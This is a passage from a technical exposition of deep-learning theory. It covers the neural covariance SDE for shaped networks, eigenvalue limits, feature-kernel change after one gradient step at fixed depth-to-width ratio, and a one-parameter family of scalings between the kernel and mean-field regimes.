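Φₗ₊₁ = Φₗ + √(2/n) Φₗ ξₗ, which becomes dΦ = √2 Φ dB.

There is no drift, and the kicks are proportional to the current value. This process is a *geometric Brownian motion*. Since the square of the kick averages 2 dt, the logarithm drifts downwards:

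d ln Φ = −dt + √2 dB.

If the kernel starts at 1, its logarithm after L layers is Gaussian with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n, as in the earlier chi-squared calculation. At L/n = 0.5, the kernel's mean is still 1, but its median is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, and the kernel lies between 0.22 and 1.65 in about two thirds of random networks.

A shaped leaky ReLU network has the same one-input limit, because ν(1) = 0 and both slopes tend to 1. Shaping therefore lowers the log-variance from 5L/n in an ordinary ReLU network to 2L/n. When depth equals width, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4 instead of 9.

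### The equation for several inputs

Suppose the kernel Φₗ of one layer is known for a set of inputs. Each neuron of the next layer then takes Gaussian values on these inputs, with covariance Φₗ, and the n neurons are independent. The next kernel is an average over these neurons, and it has two parts:

Φₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Φₗ(x, x′) + ν(ρ) √(Φₗ(x, x) Φₗ(x′, x′))/n + Rₗ(x, x′)/√n + smaller terms

(The kernel here includes the constant that keeps the average signal level, 2/(s₊² + s₋²), which tends to 1.) The ν term is the activation's contribution. R is the random error of the average, and it comes from the Gaussian weights. Since the activation is nearly linear, R is to leading order the error in an average of products of Gaussians, and the standard formula for Gaussian fourth moments gives

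Cov(R(x, x′), R(y, y′)) = Φ(x, y) Φ(x′, y′) + Φ(x, y′) Φ(x′, y).

Let Σ(Φ) be the table of these covariances and b(Φ) the table of drifts ν(ρ) √(Φ(x, x) Φ(x′, x′)). As depth and width grow at a fixed ratio, Li and colleagues proved, the whole path of the kernel through the layers converges in distribution to the solution of

dΦ = b(Φ) dt + Σ(Φ)^(1/2) dB,

starting from the inner products of the inputs divided by n₀. This is the *neural covariance SDE*.

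Given the final kernel, the network's outputs on all inputs are jointly Gaussian, with the kernel as their covariance. But the kernel differs from one random network to the next, so the outputs follow a mixture of Gaussians. At infinite width and fixed depth, every random network has the same kernel, and the outputs are exactly Gaussian. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, 2026) uses this mixture as the starting point for a theory of Bayesian networks.

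For two inputs the equation is easiest to read in terms of the angle θ between their activation vectors:

dθ = −[(c₊ − c₋)²/(2π)] · (1 − θ cot θ) dt + sin θ dB

The activation pulls the angle θ towards zero. The weights change it randomly without shifting its average, and these changes vanish when θ reaches 0 or π. Even in a linear network (c₊ = c₋), every pair of inputs therefore ends up parallel or opposite if L/n is large enough. This happens because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, so eventually only an input's component along that direction matters. In the linear network, the probability of ending up opposite is the initial angle divided by π, or about 40% for an initial correlation of 0.3. Shaping thus removes the immediate collapse but not the slower one caused by the weights, and Li and colleagues warn that shaping alone is insufficient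 when L/n is large.

### How well the equation describes finite networks

Li and colleagues tested the equation on 8,192 random shaped networks with a width and depth of 150, using c₊ = 0, c₋ = −1 and an initial correlation of 0.3. The distribution of the final correlation closely matched the SDE's. The median was about 0.55, and roughly one network in five had a final correlation above 0.9.

The infinite-width theory keeps only the drift, dρ = ν(ρ) dt, which for these settings gives a correlation of 0.38 for every network. Someone who tuned the slopes with that formula would underestimate the typical correlation and miss the one network in five that has nearly collapsed.

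In experiments at L = n, the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the network samples and the SDE samples shrank like 1/√n as the networks widened. The SDE also takes little compute to simulate, because the step only has to be small compared with L/n. With steps of 0.01, 100 updates of a small table replaced 150 multiplications by random 150 × 150 matrices.

These tests cover only the start of training. They show that the equation gives the right distribution of kernels for moderately sized networks, and a theory of training can build on this result.

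### Too much and too little shaping

Suppose the slopes are 1 + c/nᵖ for some other power p, with c₊ ≠ c₋. The activation then shifts the correlation by an amount of order 1/n²ᵖ per layer, while the random fluctuations stay the same size. Li and colleagues proved that only p = 1/2 gives a limit in which both affect the correlation.

| Power p | Total effect of the activation at fixed L/n | Limit of the kernel |
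|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Infinite | All correlations equal 1 |
| 1/2 | Finite | The neural covariance SDE |
| Above 1/2 | Zero | That of a linear network, with kicks but no drift |

With too little shaping, the kernel collapses over about n²ᵖ layers, far fewer than n. Li and Nica (2023), in *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, therefore let the depth grow like n²ᵖ. With p = 1/4, for example, a network of width 10,000 would have 100 layers and slopes that differ from 1 by about 0.1. The activation's total effect then stays finite, but the depth-to-width ratio L/n goes to zero, so the random fluctuations vanish. In this limit, the feature kernel Φ follows the ordinary differential equation dΦ = b(Φ) dt, whose solution is not random.

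The random term of the SDE depends only on L/n, and the drift depends on the depth multiplied by the squared difference in slopes. Weakening the activation enough to prevent collapse therefore does not by itself make the kernel random.

Li and Nica point out that a residual network with its blocks scaled by 1/√L leads to the same deterministic equation. By their formulas, this holds for correlations but not for the whole kernel, because the residual network's kernel also grows by a factor of e^(1/2) from the first layer to the last. This factor cancels in the correlations.

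They also found a limit for ordinary ReLU networks, where p = 0. At infinite width the gap 1 − ρ shrinks like 1/ℓ² with the layer number ℓ, so they magnified it to q = ℓ²(1 − ρ). With t = ℓ/n, this quantity follows

d ln q = (2/t) · [1 − √(2q)/(3π)] dt − 2 dt + 2√2 dB.

(The paper's equation for q itself has a sign error in one drift term. The logarithmic form, which its simulations use, agrees with its derivation.) The first term pulls q towards its infinite-width value of 9π²/2 ≈ 44. The other two are effects of finite width, and the −2 dt term explains why typical networks collapse faster than the infinite-width formula predicts. The theorem covers only times after a positive starting time, because the first term is infinite at t = 0. A fixed ratio therefore affects an unshaped network too, but only in a gap of order 1/n².

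### Smooth activations can explode

For a smooth activation function φ with φ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero, Li and colleagues replace φ(x) with s φ(x/s), where s = a√n for a constant a. Any smooth function is nearly linear close to zero, so a larger s makes the activation more linear. Shaping every layer this way is the same as dividing the network's input by s and multiplying its output by s.

The kernel again follows an SDE with the same noise, but its drift can now change the size of the signal. For one input,

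dΦ = (κ/a²) Φ(Φ − 1) dt + √2 Φ dB, where κ = ¾ φ″(0)² + φ‴(0).

The drift pulls the signal back towards 1 if κ is negative and pushes it away from 1 if κ is positive. When κ is positive, a signal above 1 grows faster the larger it gets. Without the noise, and with κ/a² = 1, a signal that starts at 2 would reach infinity at L/n = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Li and colleagues proved that, with the noise included, the signal has a positive probability of reaching infinity at a finite L/n exactly when κ > 0.

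For tanh, φ″(0) = 0 and φ‴(0) = −2, so κ = −2 and the network is stable. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has κ = 3/16 when rescaled around zero, so a softplus network can explode. Shifting its centre far enough to the right makes κ negative. This instability differs from the edge of chaos, which theorists study by taking the width to infinity first and leaving the activation unchanged. Under weak assumptions, gradients may explode there but the signal does not.

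The choice of activation also affects whether inputs grow alike. For tanh the drift of Φ(x, x′) is

−(1/a²) Φ(x, x′) (Φ(x, x) + Φ(x′, x′) − 2),

which changes the lengths of the activation vectors but cancels out of their correlation. A shaped tanh network therefore has the same correlation equation as a linear one, and only the random weights drive its inputs together or apart.

### Shaped transformers

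A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, represents each piece of text, or token, by a vector. Its attention layers mix these vectors by taking weighted averages. Repeated mixing makes the vectors similar, so a very deep transformer can suffer a form of correlation collapse called *rank collapse*. Its gradients can also vanish.

Noci and colleagues extended shaping to transformers in 2023. Roughly, they keep each attention layer close to one that leaves every token unchanged, so each layer mixes tokens only slightly and depth again acts as time. Li reports in slides that this resolved both problems, comparing shaped and standard transformers over about 150 layers by the average correlation between tokens and the size of the gradients for one set of attention weights. These measurements concern stability and don't show how much a shaped transformer's representation changes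 when it learns from data.

### The spectrum when the number of inputs grows

So far the number of inputs P has stayed fixed while depth and width grew. When P is large, it is more useful to study the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the features vary along P perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues are all equal, the layer represents every direction in the data equally well, but if a few dominate, the features have nearly collapsed onto a few directions.

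Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, derived the behaviour of the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_P in a linear network from the covariance SDE:

dλᵢ = √2 λᵢ dBᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} [λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ)] dt

The first term is the geometric Brownian motion of the one-input case. The second term makes each pair of eigenvalues repel, more strongly the closer they are. The process is called *geometric Dyson Brownian motion* because Freeman Dyson studied a similar system of repelling particles in 1962.

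Each eigenvalue feels P − 1 others, so the spectrum spreads about P times faster than a single kernel entry fluctuates. The relevant time is therefore τ = LP/n instead of L/n. The authors first take depth and width to infinity at a fixed ratio, and then take P to infinity while holding τ fixed. The individual kicks average out, and the histogram of eigenvalues converges to a deterministic curve. If all eigenvalues start at 1, this curve is the *free log-normal law*, the counterpart of the log-normal distribution for products of large random matrices. Its eigenvalues fill the interval from K(w₋) to K(w₊), where

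K(w) = e^(τw) (1 + 1/w) and w± = (−1 ± √(1 + 4/τ))/2.

| τ = LP/n | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 4.86 |

A network with five layers, a width of 10,000 and 200 inputs illustrates the case τ = 0.1. Its depth-to-width ratio is 0.0005, and each diagonal entry of the kernel varies by only about 3% between random networks. Yet small errors across the whole kernel matrix together spread its eigenvalues by a factor of more than three. A ratio that looks negligible for one input can therefore matter for a large dataset.

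The free log-normal law was tested with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights, on the final features of random linear networks. It accurately predicted the error at matched values of τ. The targets in this test were generated from the features themselves, so the error depended only on the eigenvalues. For real targets, the error would also depend on which directions of the kernel line up with the labels.

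The theorem requires linearly independent inputs, and it takes the limits one after the other. It remains open whether the same law holds when depth, width and the number of inputs all grow at once. Extending the theorem to trained networks is harder, because the derivation relies on independent weights in each layer, and gradient descent makes the weights of different layers depend on one another.

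## One gradient step in a shaped network

Mufan Li, Lorenzo Noci and Boris Hanin have extended the covariance equation of shaped networks through one step of gradient descent. They find that at a fixed depth-to-width ratio the step changes the feature kernel by an order-one amount. Li presented the work in June 2026 in the talk *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*. The University of Warwick's *Programme* for the workshop links to slides and a video but no paper, and the slides sketch the derivation without a full proof. They concentrate on a linear network with one input, the special case c₊ = c₋ = 0 of a shaped leaky ReLU network, because every step of the derivation can then be worked out by hand.

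### Backpropagation reuses the weights

In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights that no earlier layer has used. This is why the feature kernel behaves like a random walk with independent steps. Training needs derivatives as well, and backpropagation computes them by running through the same tables in reverse. Let gₗ be the gradient of the output with respect to layer l, multiplied by √n so that its entries are of order one. In a linear network,

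gₗ = √n ∂f/∂hₗ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀ gₗ₊₁/√n, starting from g_L = w.

The weight matrix Wₗ₊₁ was used to compute hₗ₊₁ from hₗ, so once hₗ₊₁ is known, Wₗ₊₁ is no longer a fresh Gaussian draw. At fixed depth, treating it as one causes an error of order 1/n, which disappears as the width n grows. When the number of layers is proportional to n, these errors add up to a finite, nonzero amount.

*Gaussian conditioning* separates the part of a table that the network has already used from the part that is still random. Suppose W is an n × n table of independent standard Gaussians, and we know only Wh and Wᵀg for two fixed vectors h and g. Let P_h and P_g be the projections onto the directions of h and g, and let W̃ be a new, independent copy of W. Then, in distribution,

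W = W P_h + P_g W − P_g W P_h + (I − P_g) W̃ (I − P_h).

The first term is the action of W on h, which we know from the forward pass. The second is the output of W along g, which we know from the backward pass. Both include the number gᵀWh, so the third term subtracts it once. The last term is the rest of W, which is as random as it was before the two passes.

A change of axes shows why the formula holds. If we rotate the inputs of W so that h lies along the first axis, and the outputs so that g does, the entries of the rotated matrix are still independent Gaussians. Wh and Wᵀg now give us the first column and the first row, and the other entries are independent of these. At a width of 1,000, the two passes reveal 1,999 of the million entries.

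### The backward pass and the learning rate

The derivation needs one more quantity besides the feature kernel Φₗ = |hₗ|²/n and the gradient kernel Gₗ = |gₗ|²/n, namely the overlap between the forward and backward signals:

Qₗ = gₗ · hₗ/√n = Σᵢ hₗ,ᵢ ∂f/∂hₗ,ᵢ

In a linear network the output is a linear function of every layer, so this sum equals f. The overlap is therefore the same in all layers and of order one. The vectors hₗ and gₗ are also almost perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between them is f/√(nΦₗGₗ), or about 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

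Now take the forward pass as known and apply the conditioning formula, with only Wh revealed so far. The gradient splits into a known part along hₗ and a fresh part perpendicular to it:

gₗ = [f/(√n Φₗ)] hₗ + √Gₗ₊₁ (I − P_h) ζₗ,

where ζₗ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. Squaring and dividing by n gives

Gₗ = Gₗ₊₁ + (1/n)(f²/Φₗ − Gₗ₊₁) + √(2/n) Gₗ₊₁ ξₗ,

with ξₗ of mean 0 and variance 1. If the backward pass used new weights, only the random term would be there. The middle term is the effect of reuse. It pulls the gradient kernel towards f²/Φₗ, so a network that happens to have a large output also tends to have large gradients in its lower layers. With t = l/n as depth time, the recursion becomes a stochastic differential equation that runs from the output back to the input:

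dG = (f²/Φ − G) dt + √2 G dB.

The NTK follows directly. Each table Wₗ₊₁ contributes Φₗ Gₗ₊₁ to it, and there are about L such terms. Writing T for L/n, the average over depth converges:

(1/L) Σₗ Φₗ Gₗ₊₁ → (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Φₜ Gₜ dt

(Li's slides omit the factor 1/T, which appears in Mukherjee (2025), in the student notes *STAT 946* on the same work.) The limit is of order one and still random.

A gradient step changes the output by about −η(f − y) times the whole NTK, which is L times this average. As in the ReLU network, the output therefore moves by an order-one amount only if the learning rate shrinks like 1/L:

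η = η₀/L, with η₀ constant.

Li contrasts this rule with µP, in which the learning rate grows in proportion to n. The learning rates differ partly because µP divides the output by n, while this network divides it by √n. It is therefore better to compare how much the activations change under each rule.

### How the feature kernel comes to move

Let Δhₗ be the change in layer l after the step. Multiplying out |hₗ + Δhₗ|²/n shows that the feature kernel changes by

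ΔΦₗ = 2Aₗ + Bₗ, where Aₗ = hₗ · Δhₗ/n and Bₗ = |Δhₗ|²/n.

A is the overlap of the change with the old activations, and B is its squared size. To follow either through the layers we also need

Cₗ = gₗ · Δhₗ/√n,

which is the amount by which the output would change if the step updated only the weights up to layer l.

C starts at zero and builds up steadily, because every table contributes its share of the correction to the output. Write r for the error f − y. The update of Wₗ₊₁ pushes the next layer by

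−(η₀r/L)(Φₗ + Aₗ) gₗ₊₁/√n,

which is along the gradient, so all L pushes move the output the same way.

The old weights also carry each layer's change forward into the next. Multiplying a vector by W/√n preserves its squared length on average if the vector is independent of W. But gₗ was computed from Wₗ₊₁, so multiplying it by the same matrix gives WWᵀgₗ₊₁/n, whose squared length is on average twice that of gₗ. Any part of Δhₗ that lies along gₗ therefore doubles in squared length, on average, when carried into the next layer. This adds the part's original squared length, C²/(nG) per neuron, to B at each layer. That amount is of order 1/n, so over L layers B reaches order L/n. A grows for a related reason. The carried change has a component along gₗ₊₁, which overlaps slightly with hₗ₊₁ because the output f is nonzero.

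In the limit, the full system for one input is

dC = −(η₀r/T)(Φ + A) G dt

dA = (f/G)(C − fA/Φ) dt + (A/Φ) dΦ + √(ΦV) dβ₁

dB = [C²/G − f²A²/(Φ²G) − V] dt + (A²/Φ²) dΦ + 2A√(V/Φ) dβ₁ + √2 V dβ₂

Here V = B − A²/Φ is the squared size of the part of the change perpendicular to h, β₁ and β₂ are independent Brownian motions, and A, B and C all start at zero. The terms with dΦ appear because the part of the change that points along h grows and shrinks together with h. (The final equation for C in the slides lacks the minus sign and the A. The missing A matters only beyond first order in η₀.)

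If C were zero in every layer, A and B would stay at zero too. Mukherjee observes the same for the version with many inputs. Because Φ and G are positive, C is nonzero whenever the network makes an error. At a fixed ratio, therefore, a step that corrects the output by an order-one amount through the hidden layers also changes the feature kernel.

When L/n is small, Φ and G stay close to 1 (for an input with |x|² = n₀), and the equations can be solved to leading order. At the last layer they give

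C ≈ −η₀r

2A ≈ −η₀ r f · L/n, plus a random term with standard deviation 0.58 η₀|r| · L/n

B ≈ η₀² r² · L/(3n)

With η₀ = 1, an initial output of 1, a target of 0 and L/n = 0.1, the term 2A is −0.10 with a random spread of 0.06, and B is 0.03. All three values shrink to zero in proportion to L/n, which recovers the kernel regime.

In the 2019 theorem on ReLU networks, the average change did not depend on the target, because the theorem kept only terms of first order in the step size. Here too, the average of rf over random networks is 1 for every target y, so the average of 2A does not depend on the target. But the average of r² is 1 + y², so the average of B grows with the size of the target and is twice as large for a target of size 1 as for a target of 0.

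### Small updates in each layer, a large change overall

The feature kernel of this network moves by an order-one amount, even though the network barely learns by µP's standard. µP makes each layer's direct update, the change in its neurons when the update to its weights is applied to its old input, as large as stability allows. The direct update is then of order one at fixed depth and of order 1/L in residual networks of growing depth, where the L updates add up to an order-one change. In the proportional limit, it is only of order 1/(L√n), a factor of √n smaller than 1/L.

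Li traces the discrepancy to the inner product of h and g, which is of order √n and not n. A change along the gradient can therefore shift the output by an order-one amount while each neuron moves by only about 1/√n. That accounts for the output. For the kernel, what matters is the extra length that the reused weights add at every layer. If each direct update has size c per neuron, the component along the gradient is lc after l layers, and the squared size of the total change is the sum

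c² (1² + 2² + … + L²) ≈ c² L³/3.

For a network of width 1,000 and depth 100, with the other quantities set to 1, the sizes per neuron are as follows.

| | Direct updates of 1/(L√n) | Direct updates of 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| Direct update in one layer | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| All direct updates, added along the gradient | 0.03 | 1 |
| Total change in the last layer | 0.18 | 5.8 |

So the typical neuron moves several hundred times further than any one layer's update would suggest. A plain network cannot use updates of order 1/L because the total change would grow like √L, as the right-hand column shows. The 1/L scaling comes from residual networks, where each block changes the signal only slightly and the amplification stays bounded.

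*Depth Dependence of μP Learning Rates in ReLU MLPs* (Jelassi, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) provides a more suitable comparison for plain networks. It derives the largest learning rate at which the mean squared change in the activations stays bounded after one step. In the paper's mean-field parametrization, the learning rate directly sets the size of a hidden layer's update, and its largest value falls like L^(−3/2). When n is proportional to L, 1/(L√n) is also of order L^(−3/2). The paper's networks use unshaped ReLUs, so the agreement is only in the power of L. Still, it suggests that the updates in the proportional limit are about as large as a deep network without skip connections allows.

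The sum of squares has been measured too, in a different limit. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, took the width to infinity at fixed depth, with mean-field scaling, and computed the feature kernel after one step on P training examples. If K is the table of inner products of the inputs divided by their dimension, layer l changes from K to

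K + (η²/P²) · (1² + 2² + … + l²) · K y yᵀ K.

In simulations of ten-layer networks with ten training examples, the measured coefficients approached the predicted ones as the width grew. This formula contains only the B part of the change because, with mean-field scaling, the initial output vanishes as the width grows, and the A part vanishes with it. In the proportional limit, the initial output is of order one, so both parts remain, and both are random.

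The formula also shows that the kernel entry for two inputs rises if both have a similar correlation with the targets and falls if their correlations have opposite signs. The step therefore draws together inputs that relate to the labels in similar ways, which a single-input calculation cannot show.

### Whether kernels should define feature learning

Li concludes that researchers should "rethink the desiderata of feature learning in terms of kernels". Li argues that the feature kernel moves in this regime and good learning rates carry over from small networks to large ones, even though the network fails the maximal-update condition. A condition on each layer's direct update would therefore exclude a network that learns features. Li proposes instead to make the update of the kernels as large as possible without anything diverging in the limit. According to the talk's abstract, only one scaling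 of the learning rate, the multipliers and the activation function achieves this. Li asserts this in the slides without proof.

The example is a good argument against judging a plain network by its direct updates. It is weaker evidence that kernels are a better criterion than neurons. For networks of fixed depth, *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) gives a neuron-level condition that counts the total change. It requires |Δhₗ|² to be of the same order as the width, which is equivalent to B being of order one. The proportional limit also meets this condition, so the two definitions agree here.

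They can differ elsewhere, and some researchers mean neurons when they speak of features. According to *Lecture notes* (2026), a course that leads from Gaussian processes to feature learning, "feature learning" originally meant that neurons become selective to patterns in the input that matter for the task. A feature kernel averages over neurons, so it cannot be used to distinguish a few neurons becoming selective from all of them changing a little. In the one-input system, the kernel is a single number and contains even less information.

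A more practical objection is that a kernel can move towards the targets without giving better predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted ridge regression with the kernels from before and after the step. The new kernel's predictions were the old ones multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This rescaling can undo some of the shrinkage caused by the penalty on large weights, but it also amplifies noise. They proved that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, feature learning of any strength does no better than a well-tuned fit with the original kernel.

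The step does help if the inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others and the target depends on that direction. Suppose there is one example for every five input dimensions, and the variance in the special direction is 11 times that in the others. The best fit with the new kernel then beats the best fit with the old one if the signal-to-noise ratio is between about 0.13 and 0.48. This ratio is the squared alignment of the target with the special direction, divided by the noise variance. So whether moving the kernel helps depends on the data, which neither Li's definition nor a neuron-level one takes into account.

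### Transferring the learning rate from small networks to large ones

*Hyperparameter transfer* means that settings tuned on a small network remain close to optimal on a large one. This avoids training the largest models repeatedly to find a good learning rate. µP achieves transfer across width, and *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves this for linear networks of any fixed depth. Its experiments with 3, 9 and 27 layers suggest that the best learning rate falls as layers are added, so a value tuned at one depth is wrong at another. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, 2023) also reports that transfer under µP fails across depth, and restores it by scaling the residual branches by 1/√L.

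The proportional limit offers a way to do the same without residual connections. One would tune η₀ on a small network, then increase depth and width together, adjust the activation function and set the learning rate to η₀/L. Li's slides include a figure of transfer experiments under this rule, and the talk's abstract reports that the experiments show transfer. Both describe the results as preliminary.

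The result would be useful if larger experiments confirm it, regardless of whether these networks learn features. It is weaker as evidence for feature learning, because transfer requires training to approach a definite limit as the network grows, and the kernel regime has such a limit too. To distinguish feature learning from kernel behavior, one would have to measure the feature kernel in the same networks and compare them with a version whose kernel is frozen.

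Transfer also does not show that the resulting networks are good. In *How to scale-up?*, a research statement that sets out the plan for this work, Noci writes that it is unclear which of the available limits uses parameters and data most efficiently, and proposes to compare them by how fast the loss falls as networks grow. The slides list a comparison with µP and with CompleteP, a related scaling rule for deep transformers, as future work.

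### Many inputs, nonlinear networks and later steps

According to the slides, the authors have also derived the system for nonlinear networks with many inputs, but the slides do not show it. Mukherjee's notes from a November 2025 lecture give parts of it for a shaped leaky ReLU and mark the work as in progress. The overlap Q becomes a table with an entry for each pair of inputs. It now varies across layers, because a neuron can have different slopes on different inputs, and follows its own random process backwards from the network's outputs.

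The gradient kernel's equation changes in a way that matters for real datasets. With P inputs, the forward pass reveals what each table does in P directions, not just one. The pull on the gradient kernel from the reused weights becomes

(1/n)(QᵀΦ⁻¹Q − P G),

where Q, Φ and G are now P × P tables, and a further term comes from the activation function. The rate of the pull is P/n per layer, which makes LP/n its total strength. This is the ratio that also controls the eigenvalues of the kernel in an untrained linear network. With 1,000 examples, then, weight reuse may be important at a depth-to-width ratio where the one-input equations make it look negligible. For the change in the feature kernel itself, the notes give only the leading source term and leave the rest unspecified. That term couples Φ and G through the errors on all the training examples, so the targets enter the equations from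 the start.

The second step starts from weights that are no longer Gaussian, but Li expects that the argument can be repeated for any fixed number of steps. Conditioning has worked in similar situations. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) uses it to prove equations for entire training runs. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to the training data, which gradient descent reuses at every step much as backpropagation reuses the weights. In both cases, each step reveals a few more directions of a large random matrix and leaves the rest as random as before.

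This is harder for deep networks, because each step would involve a new system of equations that run forwards and backwards through the layers and depend on all the earlier steps. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) treats the same coupling as the main bottleneck for residual networks. Until someone carries out the extension, the order-one change in the feature kernel is a result about the first step only, and does not show whether later steps strengthen the change, reverse it or arrange the inputs by their labels.

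## A family of scalings that joins the kernel and mean-field regimes

A large network's feature kernel keeps moving if we divide the output by the width n instead of √n, or if we keep √n and add layers in proportion to n. *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) connects these two approaches through a family of scalings with a single exponent s, which runs from 0 (the kernel scaling) to 1 (the mean-field scaling, or µP). For values in between, the network needs extra depth as it widens, but less than in proportion to its width.

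### One exponent for weights, outputs and learning rates

If every weight starts with variance 1, the family changes only the output multiplier and the learning rate:

f(x) = w · φ(h_L) / n^((1+s)/2), with learning rate ηnˢ.

The hidden layers keep their factor of 1/√n. The output before training has size n^(−s/2), so it vanishes as the network widens unless s = 0. One step still changes the output by an order-one amount, because the larger learning rate makes up for the smaller multiplier.

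Without multipliers, the same rule reads as follows, leaving out constants:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/n₀ | ηnˢ/n₀ |
| Between hidden layers | 1/n | η/n^(1−s) |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/n^(1+s) | η/n |

Yaida derived the family by requiring that activations stay of order one in every hidden layer and that all layers contribute about equally to the NTK. The first requirement does not apply to the output layer, so s remains free. A negative s would make the initial output grow with width, and an s above 1 would make the changes in the NTK grow.

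Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derived the same family from different conditions, one of which is that no layer should be effectively frozen. In Karkada's experiments with a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, training went well for s between 0 and 1. Outside that range, training diverged or became very slow, and the problem was worse in wider networks. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Dinan and colleagues used the family to set initial weights and learning rates in transformers.

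In an addendum, Yaida credits Greg Yang with pointing out that this family of scalings already appears in an appendix to the paper by Yang and Hu. Yaida's own contribution is to work out the effect of depth at each value of s.

With squared loss, training at a given exponent s is exactly the same as training a kernel-scaled network on targets n^(s/2) times larger, then dividing its output by that factor. At a width of 10,000 and s = 1, the targets are 100 times larger, so the weights have to move much further to reach them.

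### How far the kernels move

The one-hidden-layer model of Bahri and colleagues shows where the powers of n come from. With a general s and a target y, it becomes f = n^(−(1+s)/2) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ. Let λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²), which is the NTK times the factor nˢ from the learning rate, and let r = f − y be the error. After one gradient step,

λ → λ − 4ηrf/n^(1−s) + η²r²λ/n^(1−s).

Setting s = 0 and y = 0 gives back the earlier formula.

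The two changes have different sizes because the initial output is small. Over random networks, f averages 0 and f² averages n^(−s). The average of rf is therefore n^(−s), and the first change averages −4η/n for every s and every target. The average of r² is y² + n^(−s), so the second change is of order 1/n^(1−s) for any nonzero target. When s is positive, the second change dominates, so the leading change in the kernel depends on the label.

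For deep networks Yaida found the same two sizes multiplied by L. The average first-order effect is of order L/n for every s, and the second-order effect is of order

γ = L/n^(1−s).

The factor of L comes from calculations in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2022 book that Yaida wrote with Daniel Roberts and Boris Hanin. The calculations assume a smooth activation function and absorb the learning rate's dependence on depth into η.

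Yaida's γ describes the NTK, but the one-step equations for a linear network lead to the same combination for the feature kernel. At s = 0, the squared size of the change in the last layer was B ≈ η₀²r² · L/(3n) for small L/n. Making the targets n^(s/2) times larger multiplies the squared error by nˢ, so

B ≈ η₀²r² · L/(3n^(1−s)),

as long as L/n and γ are both small. The part of the change that comes from overlap with the old activations, 2A, still averages about −η₀L/n. The strict definition of representation learning therefore depends on γ too, at least in this network and for the first step.

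### How much depth to add

To keep γ fixed, the depth must grow like n^(1−s), where n is the width. The depth then grows in proportion to n at s = 0, grows like √n at s = 1/2, and stays constant at s = 1.

With s = 1/2, a network with 10 layers of width 1,000 has γ of about 0.32, since √1,000 ≈ 31.6. At a width of 4,000, the square root doubles to 63.2, so the network needs 20 layers to keep the same γ. The output divisor n^(3/4) rises from 178 to 503. If the depth stays at 10, γ drops to 0.16 and B drops from about 0.11 to 0.05 (with η₀ and r equal to 1).

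| | s = 0 | s = 1/2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ with 10 layers of width 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 10 |
| Layers for the same γ at width 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| L/n at width 4,000 with that depth | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

At s = 1/2, L/n falls as the network grows, and so does the kernel's random variation before training, which depends on L/n and not on γ. In a linear network, the standard deviation of one kernel entry is about √(2L/n) times its mean, or 14% for the smaller network and 10% for the larger. This variation continues to fall towards zero, while the change caused by the first training step stays the same size. Yaida calls this a "missing limit" because earlier work had studied only the two ends of the family.

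Representation learning does not require a random initial kernel. For s between 0 and 1, the initial kernel is deterministic in the limit, but training still changes it. At s = 0, in the proportional limit, the kernel's randomness and its movement during training both scale with L/n, so one can look like the cause of the other.

Yaida compares orders of magnitude but does not prove that a limit exists. Fixing γ also does not stop a deep ReLU network from giving all inputs the same representation. Li and Nica's work suggests that a leaky ReLU network with depth of order n^(1−s) could avoid this by using slopes that differ from 1 by an amount of order n^(−(1−s)/2).

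### Weakly and strongly coupled training

How the NTK changes during training depends on its derivative along the training path, which changes according to a second derivative, and so on without end. Training is *weakly coupled* if the later derivatives matter less and less, so that a calculation can stop after the first few, and *strongly coupled* if they all matter.

Which case applies depends on the size of γ. For networks with one hidden layer, Yaida showed that every second step along the chain adds another factor of γ. If the same pattern holds in deep networks, then at γ = 0.1 the leading correction to a frozen kernel is about 10% and the next is about 1%, up to constants. At γ = 1 the two corrections would be about equally large, so cutting the chain short would give a wrong answer.

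Training can therefore be weakly or strongly coupled when L/n is held fixed. At s = 0, γ equals L/n, which can be held at 0.01 or at 1 while the network becomes infinitely large. The kernel moves in the limit in both cases, but a few terms describe it well only at 0.01. The ReLU formula that predicted a 148-fold change in the NTK at L = n is a low-order calculation used where coupling is strong. Yaida also notes that a larger L/n brings more representation learning but also more variation between random initializations, so some intermediate ratio should work best.

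Yaida classes the mean-field limit as strongly coupled, because γ = L is at least of order one and can change only by whole layers. But Yaida overlooks another control, the size of the targets. In the small model at s = 1, the main change in the kernel is η²r²λ, which is small if the targets are small. Karkada describes an equivalent adjustment from the literature, dividing the output by a further constant k and multiplying the learning rate by k². The change in the kernel then scales as k², so a small k makes the mean-field limit weakly coupled too.

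### The three regimes compared

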